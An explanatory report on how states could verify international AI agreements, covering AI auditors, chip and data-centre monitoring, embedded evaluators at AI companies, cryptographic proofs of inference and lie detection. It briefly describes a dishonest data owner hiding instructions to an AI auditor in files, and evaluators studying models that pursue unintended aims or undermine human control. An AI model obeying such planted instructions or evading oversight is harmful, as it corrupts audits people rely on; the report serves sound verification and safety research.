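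An earlier search had missed one of the four. The AI agent it relied on to find relevant transcripts had overlooked a whole set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A treaty monitor would face the same problem with a government that had reason to leave records out. False alarms also add up at this scale. If the reviewer wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have 920 false leads to investigate.

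Forethought sketches a more ambitious tool, a confidential AI auditor. Two organisations jointly hire an AI system and agree on the questions it will answer. It examines all of one side's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both sides, along with its confidence that it had proper access and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions. Afterwards the operators delete the data from its servers. Forethought thinks the most useful versions would be technically difficult because they would need very high reliability, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits.

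Researchers have built simpler versions. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) tested an AI auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor could answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Another AI system, acting for the outsider, broke each broad question into simple ones and combined the answers. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system concluded in all 21 cases that the code did not match.

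The system was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of professional quality. Three of the questions concerned only the code, yet 18 of the 63 verdicts on them changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. A government accused of cheating based on such a verdict could reasonably object.

Rowstron limits leaks by capping the number of questions. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits, less than a third of a typical 256-bit encryption key. The cap doesn't limit how important the leaked information is, since a single "true" could confirm that a secret project exists. The prototype only imitated the secure hardware that would protect the data, and it sent material to an outside company's AI model for analysis.

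The LessWrong post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a second prototype, which runs on real secure hardware built to stop even the machine's owner from reading what is inside. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the data, the AI's instructions and the permitted output, which can be as little as one yes or no. A party that believes the AI has wrongly flagged it can submit further evidence inside the box, which would lower f. A public log records failed appeals, so a cheat cannot secretly keep appealing until one appeal succeeds.

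The data owner could still hide instructions to the AI in the files. The second prototype uses an openly available model, so a dishonest owner can test such tricks on its own copy. In Rowstron's system, a signed record would preserve the evidence, but this helps only if someone later becomes suspicious. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested a majority vote among five models from five countries, which would be harder to fool if the models had different weaknesses.

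Neither prototype can guarantee that its audit covers everything. A company might pass an audit of one set of computers while doing forbidden work on another. The LessWrong post therefore proposes that human auditors with wide access choose the questions, check that the box is connected to the company's real systems, and return regularly. An AI auditor of this kind works best as an aid to inspectors who can also check systems it has no access to.

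### Which limits on AI development could states check?

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Most verification proposals therefore focus on the chips that train and run AI models.

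*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Monitors must check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
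|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Monitors rerun samples of declared work and check that total computing adds up | Reruns need computers that both sides trust |
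| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully built. If each caught only 30% of violations and their errors were unrelated, all six together would catch about 88%, and the last three about 66%. But if each layer also wrongly accused an honest party 5% of the time, at least one of the six would do so about 26% of the time. With the small model's other numbers unchanged, the honest party's gain from joining would then shrink from 2 to about 0.35. Monitors would do better to treat an alarm from one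 layer as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of cheating.

Researchers broadly agree that verification is possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided they had the political will and let inspectors in. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most other methods needed years of research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. States could verify some with existing hardware, but others would need major investment. Baker and colleagues warned that determined states could probably get around the first three layers until engineers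 solved a long list of problems.

States could therefore have intrusive inspections soon or discreet ones later. Physical visits can substitute for missing technology, but they raise D, and the devices meant to keep D low need more work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor added to existing chips, in under two years. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known data centres as unfinished, but they expected the methods to work because inspectors could shut down a site if they couldn't establish what it was doing.

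Hidden chips are a harder problem. Epoch AI, a research group, looked only for large sites and located ones holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

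New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need. An agreement could track most future chips from the factory, but this would not cover existing ones. Secret work could also be spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips each could cooperate on a large training run, so monitors might have to watch fairly small data centres.

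Limits on research would be harder still to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a cheater would eventually need bigger tests, which monitors could detect more easily.

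Scher lists 28 ways to check such limits. One is to have an AI system read a company's research code and report only violations. Inspectors would have to ensure that the company submits all its code and that the AI system is competent and hard to manipulate. Scher also expects AI to do much more AI research. Copies of a model are harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people.

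The time available to respond may shrink as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause the development of the most advanced AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project can match the most advanced existing systems sooner. Suppose this would take twelve months at first, but only six once computing power has doubled. Monitors who need eight months to discover and prove a violation would initially be in time, but would be too late after the doubling.

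### Who should do the inspecting?

For thirteen years under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University, covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, to see how common such arrangements were. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time, and an international institution supplied the inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied them 47.4% of the time.

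Institutional inspectors also relied on cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and shows only what past treaties had in common. The superpowers may have inspected each other because they trusted nobody else. Even so, the analysis suggests that a deal between only the United States and China would probably use mutual inspection, which exposes each side's secrets directly to its rival. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international body for a wider treaty, with continuous monitoring of computing and site visits when something looks wrong.

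Such a body would struggle to recruit because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI tools could let a small staff check more, but they would still need the skill to notice when a tool was wrong.

Governments may also be afraid to use the inspection powers a treaty gives them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute such reluctance to the political cost of accusing a country that a great power protects. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. This would make inspections more likely, but negotiators would have to agree on the trigger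 level, much as test-ban negotiators argued in 1963 over whether to allow three or seven visits. If the level were too low, honest states would face frequent inspections.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun a voluntary version of resident inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to develop AI more slowly. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it was giving six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

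Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not test the new arrangement. The reviewers had begun work under older terms that still let Anthropic veto publication, and they saw only Anthropic's internal report on whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. Anthropic asked for small wording changes but no redactions.

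Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, but could not search its systems for evidence the report had left out.

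METR had more data for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews addressed different questions, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the extra access mattered. They do show that an assessor can publicly disagree with the company that gives it access.

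OpenAI followed on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise.

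Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then judge how much a favourable report is worth, since an assessor that saw little would probably have missed any problem.

Assessors who work inside a company can also examine models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release miss dangers that arise while the company is training the model or already using it internally. Verifying a promise to develop AI more slowly requires access during development, because a violation would happen before there was a finished model to test.

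Critics doubt that such assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw the assessors' access at any time. The second problem may be harder to fix. The assessors can observe, compare and publish a judgement, but they cannot insist on a search or impose a penalty.

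Still, METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could serve as the neutral third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest. If both companies promised to slow down, METR could tell each whether the other was complying, provided it remained willing to report bad news.

### Does better analysis lead states to share less?

Daley argues that better AI could make verification between states harder. The same tools that find a forbidden training run can extract other secrets from the data that states share to prove compliance. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of idle or broken chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and study it years later with stronger AI. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement can cite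 this doubt to demand closer monitoring, which makes the state fear spying even more.

The small model shows when this would happen. Suppose a set of records gives monitors a p of 0.4, and the harm from disclosing them, D, is 1. Better AI then raises p to 0.6 and D to 3.5. An honest party now expects a payoff of 4 − 1 − 3.5 = −0.5 from joining, so it refuses. If it hands over only half the records, and this halves both p and D, then D is 1.75 and the party joins. But p is now 0.3, which is lower than before the AI improved and only just enough to deter cheating. If D had risen only to 2, the party could have shared all the records and the agreement would have been stronger. Daley's loop therefore depends on whether AI extracts secrets faster than it improves the detection of cheating.

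Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that monitors would be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state would be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. The AI auditors are attempts at this. If a secure box can release only a yes or no, a better AI inside it can raise p while the other side still receives only one bit. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) makes a compatible proposal for commercial AI services, in which customers could inspect each piece of information that leaves a protected system.

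Small disclosures still accumulate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of how people could oversee AI systems, concludes that even accurate records of an exchange can add up to a substantial leak. With Rowstron's limit of 80 bits per audit, weekly audits could release 4,160 bits a year. Negotiators would need to limit the total disclosed over the life of an agreement, as well as the amount disclosed in each audit.

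Filters also can't stop a rival from combining the official answers with what it learns elsewhere, such as from satellite images, job advertisements and equipment purchases. Daley cites tests in which researchers measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that these don't show whether a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state. On this evidence, filters could plausibly weaken the first part of the loop, where better analysis exposes more of what a state hands over.

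Filters that report only a yes or no may do less to reduce the doubt, and could even add to it. A government that receives such an answer has to trust the filter that produced it, and its domestic opponents can ask why nobody may see the evidence. An ally deciding whether to join sanctions would have the same question, so a filter that lowers D could also lower L.

Daley recommends that rivals test monitoring tools together before they negotiate, checking how well the tools detect cheating and how much information they leak. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing over two decades and developed much of what became the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially among companies and scientists.

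## Can secure computation prove compliance without revealing secrets?

Secure computation, which produces a result from secret data without revealing the data, could lower the disclosure cost D without lowering the detection rate p. The intrusive inspections described earlier kept an honest party out of the deal because D was 4. If inspectors could reach the same verdict with D at 1, the party would join and comply.

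*A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) listed less intrusive checks on agreements among the possible benefits of such methods. Garfinkel also warned that computing on confidential data was inefficient, and thought it premature to predict that any of the new methods would matter as much as the most transformative earlier technologies. The computational overhead has since fallen greatly for some tasks, but the methods differ in what they hide and whom the parties must trust.

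### Five tools and the trust they require

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope that its sender can open later but whose contents the sender cannot change. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) build one by raising one of two public numbers to a secret power. In a toy version, a government picks a secret exponent, raises 2 to that power for "no" or 3 for "yes", and publishes the remainder after dividing by 23. If it commits to "yes" with the exponent 4, it calculates 3⁴ = 81 and publishes the remainder, 12. It opens the commitment by revealing the 4.

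A rival who sees the 12 learns nothing, since 2¹⁰ also leaves a remainder of 12. But a government that found this other exponent could open its "yes" as a "no". Finding it is easy with small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the numbers have many hundreds of digits. The parties therefore don't need a trusted person to hold the envelope, but they have to believe that this problem, called the discrete logarithm, is hard. They must also pick the two public numbers at random so that neither side knows a shortcut.

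A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. Equal totals show that the bags held the same number, but the random marbles hide how many came from the bags. Bob doesn't have to trust Alice, because if she rigged one pair to cover up a difference and couldn't predict his choices, he would leave that pair unchecked only one time in ten.

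Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined secrets. Suppose three governments want to know how many AI data centres they have in total. A government with 20 splits that number into random pieces that add up to 20, such as 71, −90 and 39, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others. The others do the same. Each government adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. Two governments that share their numbers with each other can work out the third's by subtracting their own from the total. Each must also trust the others to enter their true numbers.

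Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. In a toy version, a company hides the numbers 12 and 30 by adding 40 to one and 17 to the other. An outsider adds the results, 52 and 47, and returns 99. The company subtracts the 57 it added and gets 42. Full versions, which have existed since 2009, can handle any calculation. The company need not trust the outsider with its secrets, but whoever holds the key reads the answer first, so an inspector would need a further guarantee that the company reports it honestly. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* applies the method to arms control.

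Trusted hardware is a chip with a sealed area that runs an agreed program and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. Two companies could send it their customer lists and get back only the number of names in common. Trusted hardware is far faster than the purely mathematical methods, but the parties must trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody can break into the sealed area.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

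Past nuclear treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers. A limit on warheads in storage would require proof that an object is a real warhead, without revealing how to build one. Engineers have tried machines that measure the warhead and then show only a green or red light. But the inspected country might tamper with the electronics, and the inspectors might use the electronics to spy. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that never measures the secret design information.

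1. The inspector picks a reference warhead that she has good reason to think is genuine, for example by taking it from a deployed missile.
2. In private, the host prepares sets of detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. The host preloads each set with the negative of the image that a real warhead should produce. Detectors behind the densest parts get the most bubbles.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of view, and decides at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the item under test.
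4. Both sides monitor the neutron source while it fires through the items.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. Behind a genuine item, the image and its negative add up to the same agreed total everywhere, apart from random noise.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles. If a real warhead would add 300, the host preloads 700. A fake that lets more neutrons through and adds 400 brings the total to 1,100. Random noise typically shifts the count by only about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the difference stands out. If the item is genuine, the inspector sees only the agreed total, which she already knew.

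A host with a fake warhead could preload a set of detectors with the negative of the fake, but it can't know where the inspector will put that set. With one reference and one test item, the inspector will put it behind the genuine warhead half the time. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

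Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated the probability that a host could cheat undetected with one reference and nine test items. The host does best by making all nine test items fake and preparing nine matching negatives. The cheating then goes undetected if the one honest negative lands behind the reference, which happens a tenth of the time. If the inspector misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host escapes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The probability of detection, p in the small model, would therefore be 0.81 after a single round, well above the 0.3 needed.

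Philippe and colleagues also built the system, using steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. A matching arrangement gave flat counts, and three altered arrangements were easy to spot. When they replaced one steel cube with an aluminium one, the evidence was weaker, since a genuine item would give such a result about 1.3% of the time. They used only one angle and one neutron energy, so a carefully made fake warhead would be a much harder test.

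The secrecy also depends on careful preparation, because if the host misaligns a warhead, part of its image may remain on the detectors. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film, as a physical commitment. The host then checks the detectors in private before releasing them, and the inspector can use the film to confirm that the host did not alter them. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another approach, which uses a filter of unknown composition to disguise the reading. Inspectors could learn at most the combined contents of the warhead and filter, and one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that total useless to a spy.

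### Committing to a rule that stays secret

A party may want to commit to a rule without revealing it. Goethe tried this to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, but the lawyer leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. Suppose a seller's secret price is 6, or 110 in binary, and the seller seals each digit separately. The buyer says the item is worth 3 to them, so there is no sale, and the seller must prove that the price is at least 4. A three-digit binary number is at least 4 exactly when its first digit is 1, so the seller proves that and keeps the other digits sealed. If the buyer had said 2, the seller would have to prove that the price is at least 3, by proving that the first or second digit is 1 and that the first or third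 digit is 1, without revealing which digits are 1. The buyer learns only that the price was too high, and the seller cannot change the price after hearing the buyer's answer.

The method works for any rule that someone can write as a computation. Whoever sets the rule can also prove properties of it in advance, such as that a buyer can never gain by lying. An inspectorate could use this to commit to a secret level of computing activity that triggers an inspection. A host could not aim to stay just below the level, and the inspectorate could not lower it later to harass someone. But each result would narrow down what the level is, so the inspectorate would have to replace it from time to time.

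Secure computation can expose a broken promise but can't punish it. In the small model, it can bring p close to 1 for this kind of cheating, but L still depends on courts or other governments. The parties must also state exactly what they want proved, which Canetti and colleagues consider a main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in practice. For example, "the price was above the offer" is precise enough to prove, but "this AI model is safe" is too vague.

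### Proving what an AI system did

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts proofs about AI by what they certify. A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced an output. A proof of training shows that each update to a model followed the stated procedure on the stated data. Other proofs certify only some property of the training, for example that the developer added the promised noise to protect privacy.

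Proofs of inference have advanced quickly. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and later proves that a reply came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that runs on a single graphics chip.

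*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method that reveals only the values along a path through the network. It takes milliseconds on a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on the same model. However, each proof discloses the weights along the path.

Training is harder to prove than inference because it involves a long series of steps that depend on each other. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls training orders of magnitude more complex. Researchers have made progress by proving narrower claims. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model, while *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a stated score.

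| System | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | A reply fits a committed model with 400 billion parameters | 70–95 times the cost of the reply; proof of 18.8 MB |
| Sable | A committed model with 32 billion parameters produced a whole reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), 41–50 times as long as the reply; about 6 cents |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each step of a small update followed the rules | 17–31 seconds per step |
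| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished model reaches a stated score | 16–131 seconds for 0.125–13 billion parameters, plus about two minutes per billion to commit to the weights |

At these prices, no operator would prove every reply, but inspectors could check a sample. Suppose an operator commits to all its replies, and inspectors then choose 1% of them at random. If 300 replies came from a forbidden model, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Proving the sampled replies would add 41% to 95% to the operator's computing bill.

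In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, and the system would accept a reply that someone had cut short. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops, but its proofs leak information. About 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct a secret model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Both systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which changes it slightly. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its proofs apply to the replies customers receive only if the operator serves them that version.

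The training proofs are further from what a treaty would need. Proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning one after another would take two to four days, although a laptop could check the final proof in a fifth of a second. Proving a score takes less computing because the amount needed does not depend on how long the training took. For the same reason, a score proof doesn't show how much computing the developer used for training, so it couldn't verify a cap on the size of training runs.

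### Secure chips and AI referees

Special chips could avoid most of this overhead. In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEG), Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a proposal to give each AI chip a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had done, or it could block forbidden work. Reliable reports would raise p, while blocking would lower g, because the owner could no longer use that chip to cheat.

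No government would want to rely on a processor its rival had designed. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could build its own version of the processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two versions gave different results. A hidden flaw in one would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. If the security parts added 5% to a chip's cost, doubling them would raise that to 10%, which Aarne and Petrie think buyers could bear.

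Chips could also be compromised at the factory. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. That might deter a secret training run, which needs many chips. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to steal a powerful model, and the inspectors would almost certainly miss it.

Some questions, such as whether a laboratory's research code serves a forbidden purpose, are too vague to settle with a proof and would take too long to compute on encrypted data. An AI model that both sides trust could read the code inside a sealed computer and return a short answer, as in Forethought's proposal for a confidential auditor and Rowstron's prototype. The parties would have to rely on the model's judgement and the computer's seal rather than the mathematical guarantee of a cryptographic method.

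A proof of inference could remove part of this reliance by showing that the agreed model gave the verdict. At Sable's price, a proof for a short document would cost a few cents. However, companies designed these proofs for customers, who already know what they asked. An auditor's question would contain the secret code, and a Sable proof could leak it to the other side. A system that hid the question would prevent the leak, but the model could still reach the wrong verdict.

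### What a proof leaves out

A proof can show that someone calculated correctly from certain data, but not that the data are accurate and complete. A government could prove that its declared chips add up to 50,000 while leaving out another 100,000. Sensors that sign their data help only if nobody has staged what they measure. The warhead test measures the object itself, but only if the host presents it. Glaser and Goldston call the search for undeclared warheads very important, but their method doesn't cover it.

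Hidden hardware limits FlexHEG in the same way. Aarne and Petrie expect that a cheater could stockpile ordinary chips or secretly make new ones, and they want intelligence agencies to look for both. A cheater will choose whichever route is safest. If proofs caught 99% of violations on declared chips but intelligence agencies found only 25% of secret sites, p would be 0.25 and the party in the small model would cheat. Better proofs would not change that until the agencies found more of the secret sites.

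Smart contracts have a similar weakness. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, often on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Two governments could each deposit money and have the program pay one side's deposit to the other whenever inspectors report that the first side broke the agreement. This could make penalties more certain, because the program would act on every report, while a government might ignore some.

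A smart contract could penalize a government for violating an agreement by taking money it had deposited, but the program cannot detect the violation on its own. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, calls the link between digital contracts and the physical world the fundamental challenge for such contracts. The program would act on a forged report just as it would on a true one, so anyone who controlled the reports would control the money. The penalty also could not exceed the deposit, and few governments would deposit enough to outweigh a military advantage.

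In Gans's model, technology that lowers the cost of proving compliance can reduce how often a party must be checked. Suppose keeping a promise costs one party 4, proving it costs 2, and losing a dispute costs 10. The other party must then check at least half the time, since 4 ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.5. If a shared record made proof free, checking 40% of the time would be enough. If proof cost more than 6, the first party would break its promise however often the other checked. Gans also warns that digital evidence is easier to tamper with, which may make it harder to convince a court.

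### Could AI break the cryptography?

Several of these methods rest on problems that experts believe are hard, and in October 2026 an AI system overturned two well-known beliefs of this kind. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could do much better than n² steps for a list of n numbers, or much better than n³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

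The direct effect on security is negligible. The exponents fell from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, which saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. Widely used encryption does not depend on either assumption. Computers could already solve both problems in a reasonable time, while the best known attack on a typical modern key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. Shrinking that exponent in the same proportion as for 3SUM would leave about 2¹²⁷·⁹⁵ steps, which is still impractical.

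The result weakens the main argument for trusting such assumptions, which is that many capable people have tried to break them and failed. People had also failed for decades with 3SUM. Nobody has proved that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove that encryption is secure, because it would show only that some problems have hard cases, whereas encryption needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break.

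A break in the cryptography would harm some methods more than others. In the toy commitment, the published 12 could stand for a yes or a no, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the answer. A government that could compute discrete logarithms could cheat when opening a new commitment, but it couldn't read its rival's old ones. Encrypted data are more exposed, because a rival can store them now and read them after a breakthrough. Canetti and colleagues note that a large quantum computer would also break the discrete logarithm, and that replacements exist. The warhead test's secrecy doesn't depend on any hard mathematical problem, because the bubble counts contain no secret.

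A government whose AI first found a way to break the cryptography would have good reason to keep it secret, and its rival would go on trusting the old proofs. This is a reason to prefer methods that rely on few assumptions. Sable, for instance, uses a conventional method of computing digital fingerprints, although Solberg says a newer kind would cut the computation needed to compress the proofs several-fold.

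Software errors are probably a more immediate danger than a mathematical breakthrough. When Solberg removed a single limit from Sable's checks, the system accepted a forged calculation it had previously rejected. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that their method is sound, but only tested the software that implements it. Rivals could each write their own checking program and accept a proof only when both programs pass it. This would catch many such errors, but not a flaw in the method itself.

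## Would reliable lie detection make promises believable?

Cryptographic proofs cover only what a party chooses to declare. With a lie detector, inspectors could also check for undeclared data centres by asking an official, or an AI system that works for the government, whether any exist. A reliable detector would raise the detection rate p and lower the false alarm rate f without inspectors having to search any buildings.

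A lie detector tests whether speakers believe what they are saying. It can therefore expose a lie about the present, such as a denial that a secret site exists. But a promise concerns the future, and people can sincerely make promises that they or their country later break.

### What a perfect detector would leave unsolved

Suppose a perfect detector confirms that a president means to keep a treaty. The president may still change their mind later, or lose office to someone who never supported the treaty. If there is a 10% chance each year that a leader unwilling to keep the treaty takes over, the treaty has only a 59% chance of lasting five years, even if the president who signed it was sincere.

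A speaker may also say something false sincerely because nobody has told them the truth. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy that Moscow would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. The missiles were already on their way, but his government had not told him, so he would have passed any lie detection test. A government that expects inspectors to test its envoys has a reason to send people who know little. Inspectors would need to find out who runs the secret programmes and question those people.

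The power shifts that Powell described are an even harder problem, because better information does not remove them. With a perfect detector, a party in the small model complies if L is at least g. If L is 10 and the party's growing strength raises g from 2 to 12, it will break the deal even knowing the other side will find out. Its leader may have been honest when signing the treaty and may be equally honest about leaving it. Patell and Guest examine such changes in a state's intentions in the context of promises about advanced AI.

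Repeated tests would help in some cases, since they replace one promise about the future with a series of reports about the present. But a yearly test could still come too late to stop a forbidden project that takes nine months.

A perfect lie detector would help most with the other obstacle to agreement, private information. In July 1914, Berlin could have used one to learn whether the Russian foreign minister's warning was a bluff.

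### How well can software catch people lying?

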